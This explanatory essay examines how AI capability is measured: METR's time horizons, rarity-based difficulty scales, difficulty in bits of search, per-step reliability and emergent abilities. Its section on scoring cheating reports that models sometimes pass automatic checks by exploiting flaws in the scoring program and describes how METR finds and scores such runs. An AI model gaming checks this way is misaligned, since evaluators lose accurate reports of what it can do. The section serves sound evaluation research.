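METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, rates each model by its time horizon, usually the length of task that the model completes in half of its attempts. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to finish it. AI models typically finish the same tasks several times faster. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and gave OpenAI's o3 a horizon of about 110 minutes.

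METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do its tasks as quickly as they can. For most tasks it takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed, and for some it relies on expert estimates. It then runs an AI model six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts success from the logarithm of the human time, a step also outlined in Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. The curve can be written as

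ln(p / (1 − p)) = β(ln h − ln t)

where p is the model's chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon and β is the slope of the curve. This is the item response model with varying slopes, except that here the slope belongs to the AI model and not to the problem. The model's ability is ln h and the task's difficulty is ln t. Test makers usually have to estimate difficulty from the answers, whereas METR gets it from a clock.

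*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists the horizons of several well-known models. The last two columns compare these horizons with the oldest model's.

| Model | Time horizon | Multiple of GPT-3.5's horizon | Doublings since GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 30 seconds | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | 4 minutes | 8 | 3 |
| o1 | 40 minutes | 80 | 6.3 |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours | 360 | 8.5 |
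| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 1,440 | 10.5 |

METR measures the length of single, connected pieces of work. It does not treat a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at the same time. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem.

### What doubles when the horizon doubles

A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that take professionals two hours, which is twice as long as the tasks on which a model with a one-hour horizon succeeds equally often. This ratio is the same in any unit of time, and it would stay the same if every professional worked twice as fast, because all the horizons would halve.

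A model with a two-hour time horizon is twice as able as one with a one-hour horizon only if a two-hour task requires twice as much ability as a one-hour task, and METR's data can't show that. The longer task may just have more steps of the same kind, so a small gain in reliability at each step could double the horizon.

We could instead treat ln h as the ability, as the formula does. Every doubling of the horizon then adds the same amount, and Claude Opus 4.6 is 7.5 doublings ahead of GPT-4. But the ratio of their abilities depends on the unit, as it did with Altman's logarithm of resources. It is 4.7 if we count doublings from one minute and 1.9 if we count from one second.

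The essay *General capability* argues that a model's time horizon is roughly an exponential function of its total score on METR's tasks. Suppose a set of 100 tasks has ten for each doubling in length between one minute and 17 hours. Doubling a model's horizon from one hour to two would raise the number of tasks it solves from about 59 to about 69, an increase of only 17%. If the horizon grew exponentially over time, the score on these tasks would grow linearly.

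The essay also questions whether time horizons and the ECI are independent evidence that progress sped up in 2024. Researchers choose benchmarks partly based on what current models can do, which could distort both measures in the same way.

Human time is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. METR averages only the successful attempts, so a task that everyone finishes in eight hours has the same length as a task that one person in five finishes in eight hours. The professionals are also new to each project, and METR thinks its times are probably too long for people who know their project well. If knowing the project halved the time for eight-hour tasks but saved nothing on one-hour tasks, the ratio between them would fall from 8 to 4.

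### Ratios that depend on the success rate

METR also publishes 80% horizons, which are much shorter. The ratio between two models' horizons is the same at every success rate only if their curves have the same slope. In this invented example, model A has a slope of 1 and model B has a slope of 2.

| Required success rate | A's horizon | B's horizon | A's horizon divided by B's |
|---|---|---|---|
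| 50% | 4 hours | 2 hours | 2 |
| 80% | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 |
| 99% | 2.4 minutes | 12 minutes | 0.2 |

A's horizon is twice B's at 50% success but only a fifth of B's at 99%. METR finds that 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, which suggests that slopes have not changed much. It expects similar growth at 99% but doesn't measure it, because that would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

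A model's success rate can vary widely among tasks whose length is close to its 50% horizon. GPT-5 has a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. It always succeeded on about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Something other than length must explain most of these differences.

### Few long tasks

When a range of task lengths contains few tasks, a handful of results can move the whole curve. According to *How to game the METR plot*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on almost 60% of tasks between one and two hours but got a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. It had failed all six samples between two and four hours, most of which came from cybersecurity contests.

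The problem gets worse as models improve. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had, so METR could not find the level at which it would usually fail. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 is 12 hours, twice that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, but Lee points out that the confidence interval runs from 5 to 66 hours. Even if GPT-5.2's six hours were exact, the true ratio could be from 0.8 to 11. METR has since warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks.

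Ratios also changed when METR enlarged its task set in January 2026. METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, with changes ranging from a 57% fall to a 55% rise. The ratio between the horizons of the two models at these extremes changed by a factor of 3.6. Most of the new estimates were within the old confidence intervals, but the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, which raised the implied growth from tenfold a year to 17-fold. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* had found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019, or a little over threefold growth a year.

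The statistical method affects horizon estimates more as fewer tasks remain unsolved. METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older models.

### How to score cheating

AI models sometimes pass an automatic check without doing the task as intended, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. METR searches for such runs with language models, with keywords and by hand. Several people review the suspicious ones before METR changes any scores.

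How METR treats runs with cheating can change the horizon a lot. Suppose a model passes the check in half of its runs on 16-hour tasks, but cheats in half of those passes. If the slope is 1 and METR accepts every pass, the 50% horizon estimated from these tasks is 16 hours. Leaving out the runs with cheating gives 8 hours, and counting them as failures gives 5.3. The 16-hour figure measures how well the model passes checks, while the 5.3-hour figure measures how often it does the work properly, which also depends on its tendency to cheat.

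### Other kinds of work

METR's tasks have clear instructions and answers that a program can check. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other areas, including self-driving and computer use, with less reliable data. It found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. METR expects a single model's horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work, so no single number of hours describes what the model can do.

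In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the tasks are unrealistic and that the human times come from a small, biased sample of METR's peers. The tasks involve no cooperation or competition, and mistakes rarely have serious consequences. METR acknowledges much of this and found that performance dropped substantially when it judged the work as a whole instead of using automatic checks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares the trend with data on real work inside OpenAI. At an 80% success rate, the horizon there grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart predicted. These criticisms apply more strongly to using the horizon to forecast job automation than to using it to compare models on the same tasks.

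In November 2026, METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that it estimates would take people far longer. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the results. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a press report that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. But METR's staff found none of the evaluations that AI models designed for them useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The number of hours such work takes doesn't measure how good it is.

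### Difficulty as the share of people who succeed

The 18 scales of Romero and colleagues, which rate a problem by how rare success would be in the world's population, come from an earlier system called ADeLe. In that system, a language model uses written rubrics to rate a problem's demands from 0 to 5 or more. The scales include logical reasoning and the volume of material in the problem. ADeLe's rule of thumb was that each further level makes success about ten times as rare.

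Romero and colleagues call these ratio scales, but their revision of ADeLe moved the zero. The original level was log₁₀(√10 / p), where p is the share of people who succeed, and the revision lowered every level by 0.5. A problem that everyone can solve moved from 0.5 to 0. Problems at levels 2.5 and 4.5 moved to 2 and 4, which changed the ratio between their levels from 1.8 to 2.

The new zero is easier to justify, since the share of people who succeed at a task can't exceed 100%. However, it represents tasks that everyone can do, not a complete lack of ability. An AI that can only just do those tasks would be at level 0, although it might be able to hold a conversation and count change.

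Their paper also describes the rubrics in a way that doesn't match the formula. It says that doubling a demand should halve the log-odds of success. If a problem at level 1 has log-odds of 2 (an 88% chance of success), a problem at level 4 would have log-odds of 0.5 (62%). Under the formula, only 0.01% of people solve a problem at level 4.

Romero and colleagues compare their approach to choosing the average human foot as a unit and measuring other objects with it. But four feet is twice two feet because two two-foot lengths laid end to end make four feet. The nearest equivalent for rarity is a problem that requires two separate skills. If 1 person in 100 has each skill and the skills are independent, 1 in 10,000 has both, so two requirements at level 2 make a problem at level 4. People's mental abilities are correlated, though. If the two skills follow normal curves with a correlation of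 0.5, about 1 person in 770 has both, and the problem is only at level 2.9.

### Estimating success for the whole world

The language models base their estimates for the world's population on results from school tests, reasoning tests and a large health study. To check the method, Romero and colleagues gave the models the success rate of one group, such as younger people, and asked them to estimate the rate in the full sample, which the researchers already knew.

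The estimates were off by an average of 3 to 4 percentage points on ICAR, a set of public reasoning tests, and by 12 to 16 points on TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics and science. On TIMSS, the estimates correlated at about 0.5 to 0.7 with the full sample's success rates, while the groups' own unadjusted success rates correlated at about 0.83. The language models' adjustments therefore seem to have made the ordering of the TIMSS problems worse.

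When few people can solve a problem, even a small error in estimating their share changes the problem's level considerably. If 1% of people can solve it but the estimate is 4%, the level drops from 2 to 1.4.

The researchers then compared the rubric levels with the estimated success rates. Each step up made success about 32 times as rare on the scale for volume and 5.1 times as rare on the scale for knowledge. Going from level 2 to level 4 makes success about 1,000 times as rare for volume but only 26 times as rare for knowledge. For comprehension, the factor was about 1, so success was hardly any rarer at higher levels. On the scale for understanding other people's minds, success even tended to be more common at higher levels, probably because the scale had too few problems at levels 3 and 4. Romero and colleagues propose recalibrating the scales to correct these differences, which would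 give them a common unit, though that unit would still measure rarity.

### Difficulty in bits of search

Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, wanted to measure difficulty without relying on how well people or AI models do. His test, C-test ONE, asks them to continue sequences. It builds on a method published by Leonid Levin in 1973, which searches for a program that solves a problem by trying many programs and gradually giving them more time. If some program of ℓ bits produces the answer in τ steps, the search takes at most 2^ℓ × τ steps. The base-2 logarithm of this number is

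ℓ + log₂ τ

Levin's measure of difficulty, Kt, is the smallest value of this sum among all the programs that work.

C-test ONE replaces the computer with a small language model, called the reference machine, and the programs with descriptions in English. A description counts for more bits when the reference machine assigns its wording a lower probability after processing the start of the sequence. A phrase with a probability of 1 in 1,024 counts for 10 bits. The number of steps is the number of tokens, or pieces of words, that the machine processes before it finishes its answer.

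One sequence alternates between Michelin stars, basic tastes and days of the week. Its first 13 terms include only four of the five tastes. The main reference machine, Qwen3-14B, went back to "sweet" instead of continuing with "umami". It succeeded when given the hint "5 basic tastes", which added 31.6 bits to the difficulty. The 1,184 tokens it used added another 10.2 bits, for a total of 41.8 bits. This is an upper bound, because the program that looks for hints tries only a limited number and could miss one with fewer bits.

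Hernández-Orallo generated 151 sequences. He kept a sequence if its rule gave consistent results, no other rule was similarly simple, and the reference machine could find the right continuation from at least one description. With Qwen3-14B as the reference machine, only 51 sequences met all three conditions. He gave them to 12 AI models, three times each, and defined a model's ability as the difficulty at which its fitted chance of success is 50%.

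Models did worse as the number of bits rose, with a rank correlation of −0.79. Across the ten models that also had an ECI, ability in bits correlated with ECI at 0.87 (confidence interval 0.53 to 0.97). This is good evidence that the bits track difficulty, but not that search effort is the reason. Leaving the number of tokens out of the calculation changed the first correlation by only 0.01, and counting the characters in each sequence's lowest-bit full description gave −0.70.

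### Changing the reference machine

If bits form a ratio scale, changing the reference machine should only multiply every ability by a constant, as changing from inches to centimetres does for lengths. Hernández-Orallo repeated the measurements with Qwen3-8B, which certified 32 sequences, and Phi-4-reasoning, which certified 38. He then fitted a straight line to the 12 abilities for each pair of machines, and the lines crossed the axis at +7, +1 and −3 bits, all compatible with zero. Abilities measured with Qwen3-8B were about 1.46 times those measured with Qwen3-14B, because the weaker machine needs more bits to describe the same sequences.

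No comparable check exists for IQ or the ECI, but this one uses a small sample of 12 models. Two of them have abilities close to zero on every machine, which helps keep the fitted lines near the origin. Without those two, the results are still compatible with zero, but the intervals are wider. Individual ratios also vary more than the fitted lines suggest. The table gives the abilities of three models in bits, calculated from the points where their fitted curves cross one-third and two-thirds.

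| Model | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-8B | Phi-4-reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 160 | 239 | 152 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87 | 121 | 78 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 77 | 125 | 98 |

GPT-5.6 Sol has between 1.8 and 2.0 times Claude Haiku 4.5's ability on all three machines. It has 2.1 times Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's ability on the first machine but only 1.55 times on the third. The top of the scale is also uncertain because only ten sequences are above 190 bits, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved two of them in most of its attempts.

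Before fitting each curve, Hernández-Orallo added artificial successes at zero difficulty, twice as many as there were sequences, because he assumed that every model would solve a problem of zero bits. These added points tie all the curves to the same zero, which could have forced the result. But when he refitted the Qwen3-14B curves with fewer of them, more of them or none, no ability changed by more than 6 bits. The added points are therefore a smaller concern than the small number of models and sequences.

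Even with a larger sample, the check could support a common zero but couldn't show whether to measure ability in bits or their squares. If the abilities on two machines were exactly proportional, their squares would be too, and the line would pass through zero either way. The Rasch model leaves the same choice open. We need the theory of search behind bits to justify choosing them.

In that theory, each additional bit doubles the maximum amount of searching, so 10 more bits multiply it by 1,024. The effect of doubling a problem's bits therefore depends on how many it had to begin with. Going from 10 bits to 20 multiplies the maximum search by 1,024, while going from 80 to 160 multiplies it by 2⁸⁰, or about a million billion billion.

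Ratios of search effort also depend on the reference machine. If using Qwen3-8B as the reference machine multiplies every difficulty by 1.46, a gap of 10 bits becomes 14.6 bits, and the ratio of search effort rises from 1,024 to about 25,000. These ratios don't measure how much longer an AI model would take, because models don't find patterns by trying every possible description.

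## Why small gains in ability can greatly change what gets solved

An AI model can gain a few points on an index and then finish tasks many times as long as before. One likely reason is that long tasks have many steps, and one failed step can ruin the whole task. Shockley's eight hurdles work the same way, but a long software task may have hundreds, most of which a good model clears nearly every time.

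### The arithmetic of a chain

Suppose a model completes each step with probability p, whatever happened at the other steps, and never repairs a mistake. Its chance of finishing a task with n steps is pⁿ. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned this around to find the length of task that the model finishes at a chosen success rate s:

n = ln(s) / ln(p)

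The table sets s at 50%.

| Reliability per step | In logits | Steps in a task that succeeds half the time | Chance of finishing 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.2 | 6.6 | 0.003% |
| 99% | 4.6 | 69 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 693 | 90% |
| 99.99% | 9.2 | 6,931 | 99% |

Each row is about 2.3 logits above the previous one, and the task is about ten times as long. When failures are rare, the length is roughly 0.69 times the odds of completing a step, so equal gains in logits multiply the length by equal factors. The same gains shrink from 9 to 0.9 to 0.09 percentage points.

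The increase in tasks solved depends on how long the tasks are. If the model's success rate per step rises from 99% to 99.9%, its success rate on 10-step tasks rises from 90% to 99%, so it solves 1.1 times as many. On 1,000-step tasks, its success rate rises from 0.004% to 37%, so it solves about 8,500 times as many.

### Adding up numbers for a long time

Sinha and colleagues tested how long models can keep carrying out a simple plan. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned each word a number between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no outside knowledge or planning.

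All but the two smallest models got the first step right almost every time. But even the best model, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its attempts. A model with a constant reliability of 99% per turn would have taken 69 turns to reach that failure rate.

One reason was that the models became less accurate as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong. The largest models were still almost perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors. The more errors it contained, the more new mistakes they made. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, and suggest that it happens because training teaches models to continue a text in the most likely way. Versions of Qwen3 that reason before they answer did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

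In another experiment, the models received many words at once, and the researchers looked for the longest list that each could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 words and Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432. If the failure rate per word is constant, GPT-5 handled each word correctly 99.990% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 did so 99.948% of the time. A difference of about 0.04 percentage points in reliability per word therefore corresponds to a list five times as long.

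A higher index score doesn't guarantee a longer list. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached only 120 words, although Epoch AI gave a version of it an ECI of 146.2, compared with 140.2 for Claude Sonnet 4 with extended reasoning. Sinha and colleagues caution that doing well on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks, which allow many actions and more than one correct plan.

### Does the failure rate stay constant?

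In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord applied the same idea to METR's tasks, with minutes of human working time in place of steps. He proposed that a model has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. Its 50% time horizon is then a half-life, like that of a radioactive substance. A model with a 50% chance of completing a day's work would have a 25% chance of completing two days' work, because it has to get through both days.

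This rule also predicts that the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth of it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had estimated 15 minutes at 80% and 59 minutes at 50%, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. He found that his curves fitted about as well as METR's overall, with one fewer parameter, but he left a formal comparison to later work.

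People completed long tasks more often than a constant failure rate would predict. They completed about half of the 1.5-hour tasks, so at a constant failure rate they would have completed 6% of the 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting mistakes.

The simple chain assumes that every error ruins the task, which isn't true if a model can correct its mistakes. But learning to correct mistakes can increase the length of task a model can complete as much as learning to avoid them. Suppose a model fails at 1% of steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten failures. Only 0.1% of steps then ruin the task, and the length at which it succeeds half the time rises from 69 steps to 693.

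In February 2026, Ord dropped the assumption that the failure rate is constant, after a new analysis fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve. This curve has an extra parameter, k, for how the failure rate changes during a task. The rate falls if k is below 1, stays constant if k is 1 and rises if k is above 1. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* reported k values of about 0.6 for AI models and 0.37 for people. The table shows what a k of 0.6 would mean.

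| Task length, as a multiple of the 50% horizon | Success if the rate is constant | Success if k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 93% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 71% | 63% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 35% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 6% |

The two curves differ most for very long tasks and very high success rates. With k at 0.6, the 99% horizon is about 1/1,200 of the 50% horizon instead of 1/69. Ord adds that the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's own type of curve does, and that the data don't show which is right.

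Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, argues that none of these curves can show a failure rate falling during a task, because the same shape appears if every task has a constant failure rate but some tasks are harder than others. Suppose a model has a half-life of one hour on half of the tasks of every length and ten hours on the other half. It completes 56% of two-hour tasks. If all tasks were equally hard, it would complete 31% of four-hour tasks (0.56²). It completes 41%, because more than nine-tenths of its successes at that length come from the easier half.

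Zhao solves this by looking at repeated runs of the same task. If the failure rate is constant within each task, two successes in a row on a one-hour task should be as likely as one success on a two-hour task. If the rate rises as a task goes on, the two successes should be more likely, since neither run reaches the riskier second hour. In METR's data, no model clearly showed a falling rate. For all five leading models in the older of two data sets, the rate seemed to rise.

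The newer data set gives a weaker result. Comparing runs from different batches, which guards against shared technical faults, was possible for only five leading models, and three of them showed a rising failure rate. When Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on, none of the ten leading models showed a rising rate. The method also assumes that a long task is like a short one continued for longer. If longer tasks are harder from the first minute, the results would look the same even without a rising failure rate. The experiments with rewritten histories are more direct evidence of a rising rate, though only for models that don't reason before answering.

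### Four or five points for each doubling

GPT-5's ECI is 24.3 points higher than GPT-4's. METR's January 2026 estimates put GPT-4's time horizon at 3.5 minutes and GPT-5's at 214 minutes, a 61-fold increase, or 5.9 doublings. That is about one doubling for every 4 ECI points, though this rate is calculated from only two models.

Fits to more models give similar figures. Ho and colleagues related the capability C on their original scale to METR's horizons with the formula

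horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

The estimated time horizon is 3.8 minutes for GPT-4 and 181 minutes for GPT-5, and capability accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. The horizon doubles with each 0.19-unit increase in capability, which is about 4.3 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI estimated roughly 5 points when it launched the index.

These conversions explain how AI progress can look steady on one chart and explosive on another. Epoch AI estimates that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At 4 to 5 points per doubling of the time horizon, that corresponds to time horizons becoming 7 to 11 times as long each year.

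The fit has underestimated the time horizons of some newer models. Aigazine, a news site, reported that Epoch's scores predicted horizons of 2.6 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and 3.5 hours for GPT-5.2, whereas METR measured about five and six hours. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, a blog post, found an even closer fit with an index that Anthropic computes partly from its own unpublished benchmarks. The post predicted 18.8 hours for Claude Opus 4.7, but METR trusts its measurements only up to 16 hours. A close fit is less impressive than it looks, because any two measures that rise steadily from one generation of models to the next will be strongly correlated.

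The conversion rate may vary along the scale. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used the results of 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time a human needs to do it. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, but elsewhere it rose almost linearly with the logarithm of time. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon therefore takes a much smaller gain in ability than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their estimates also predicted results left out of the fitting better than their baseline method did.

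GPT-4's horizon is near the start of this flat stretch and GPT-5's is well beyond it, so about three of the 5.9 doublings between them may have needed little extra ability. If so, later doublings should take more ECI points. But Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had longer horizons than their ECI scores predicted. Developers may have improved their models more at software work, which METR tests, than at the other subjects in the ECI.

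### Sudden jumps from all-or-nothing marking

A test can make steady improvement look like a jump if it gives no credit for partly correct answers. Take an arithmetic problem with a ten-digit answer, and suppose that a model's errors on different digits are independent. If its accuracy on each digit rises from 80% to 95%, its chance of getting the whole answer right rises from about 11% to about 60%.

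| Digits correct | Whole answers correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

Between the first two rows, the model's accuracy on each digit rises by 20 percentage points, but it still fails almost every problem. After another 20-point rise, it solves a third of them.

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities, such as arithmetic with several digits, that smaller language models lacked and larger ones had, and that nobody could have predicted by extending the trend from the smaller models. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps in ability came from how the tests were scored. When they gave models in the GPT-3 family partial credit for nearly correct answers, arithmetic improved smoothly with size. They also found that more than 92% of the reported emergent abilities in one large collection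 of tests appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gave partial credit.

The way answers are marked doesn't seem to explain every case. In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models by how well they predicted text instead of by size. On some benchmarks, models did no better than guessing until their prediction error fell below a threshold. This remained true on two of those benchmarks when the researchers used smooth measures of success.

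A jump caused by the way answers are marked can still matter to users. A payroll office can't use a ten-digit total with one wrong digit, so for that office a small improvement can take the model from useless to useful. This doesn't show that the model's skill at arithmetic jumped by the same amount.

### Diminishing returns on one scale and not on another

Sam Altman claimed in 2025 that intelligence grows with the logarithm of resources. Whether this means diminishing returns depends on how we measure the output.

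Suppose each row of the chain-of-steps table needs ten times the resources of the row above. Reliability per step then has severe diminishing returns, with gains falling from 9 percentage points to 0.09. Measured in logits, each tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount, as in Altman's rule. The length of task that succeeds half the time grows in proportion to resources, so its returns don't diminish. If each tenfold increase added 4.6 logits instead of 2.3, task length would grow with the square of resources, and its returns would increase.

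Sinha and colleagues use this argument to defend further spending on larger models. They point out that employers often pay people for their time, so the length of the tasks a model can finish may be a better measure of its economic value than its accuracy on short questions. This is plausible for work that can't be divided into short pieces, but a company that handles only two-minute requests gains little from a model that can keep working for a week.

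In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, Ord gave a much bleaker figure, saying that halving the remaining error takes a million times as much computing power. That figure is for error in predicting text. It can't also apply to how often models fail at a step, because then the 5.9 doublings from GPT-4's horizon to GPT-5's would have required multiplying computing power by a number with 36 digits. The length of tasks that models can complete can therefore grow rapidly even when prediction error falls very slowly with added computing power.

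We can avoid choosing an ability scale by measuring what it costs to finish a particular job. Suppose each attempt costs $1, anyone can check for free whether it succeeded, and we keep trying until one does. For a 100-step job, raising reliability per step from 99% to 99.9% cuts the expected cost from $2.73 to $1.11. For a 1,000-step job that also costs $1 an attempt, the same improvement cuts the expected cost from about $23,000 to $2.72. Each job gives a real ratio of costs, but that ratio doesn't apply to the other job.

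Investors can measure both spending and benefits in dollars. If a developer's first extra billion dollars of spending saves its customers $3 billion and the second saves them $2 billion, returns are diminishing, but the second billion still saves customers more than the developer spent.
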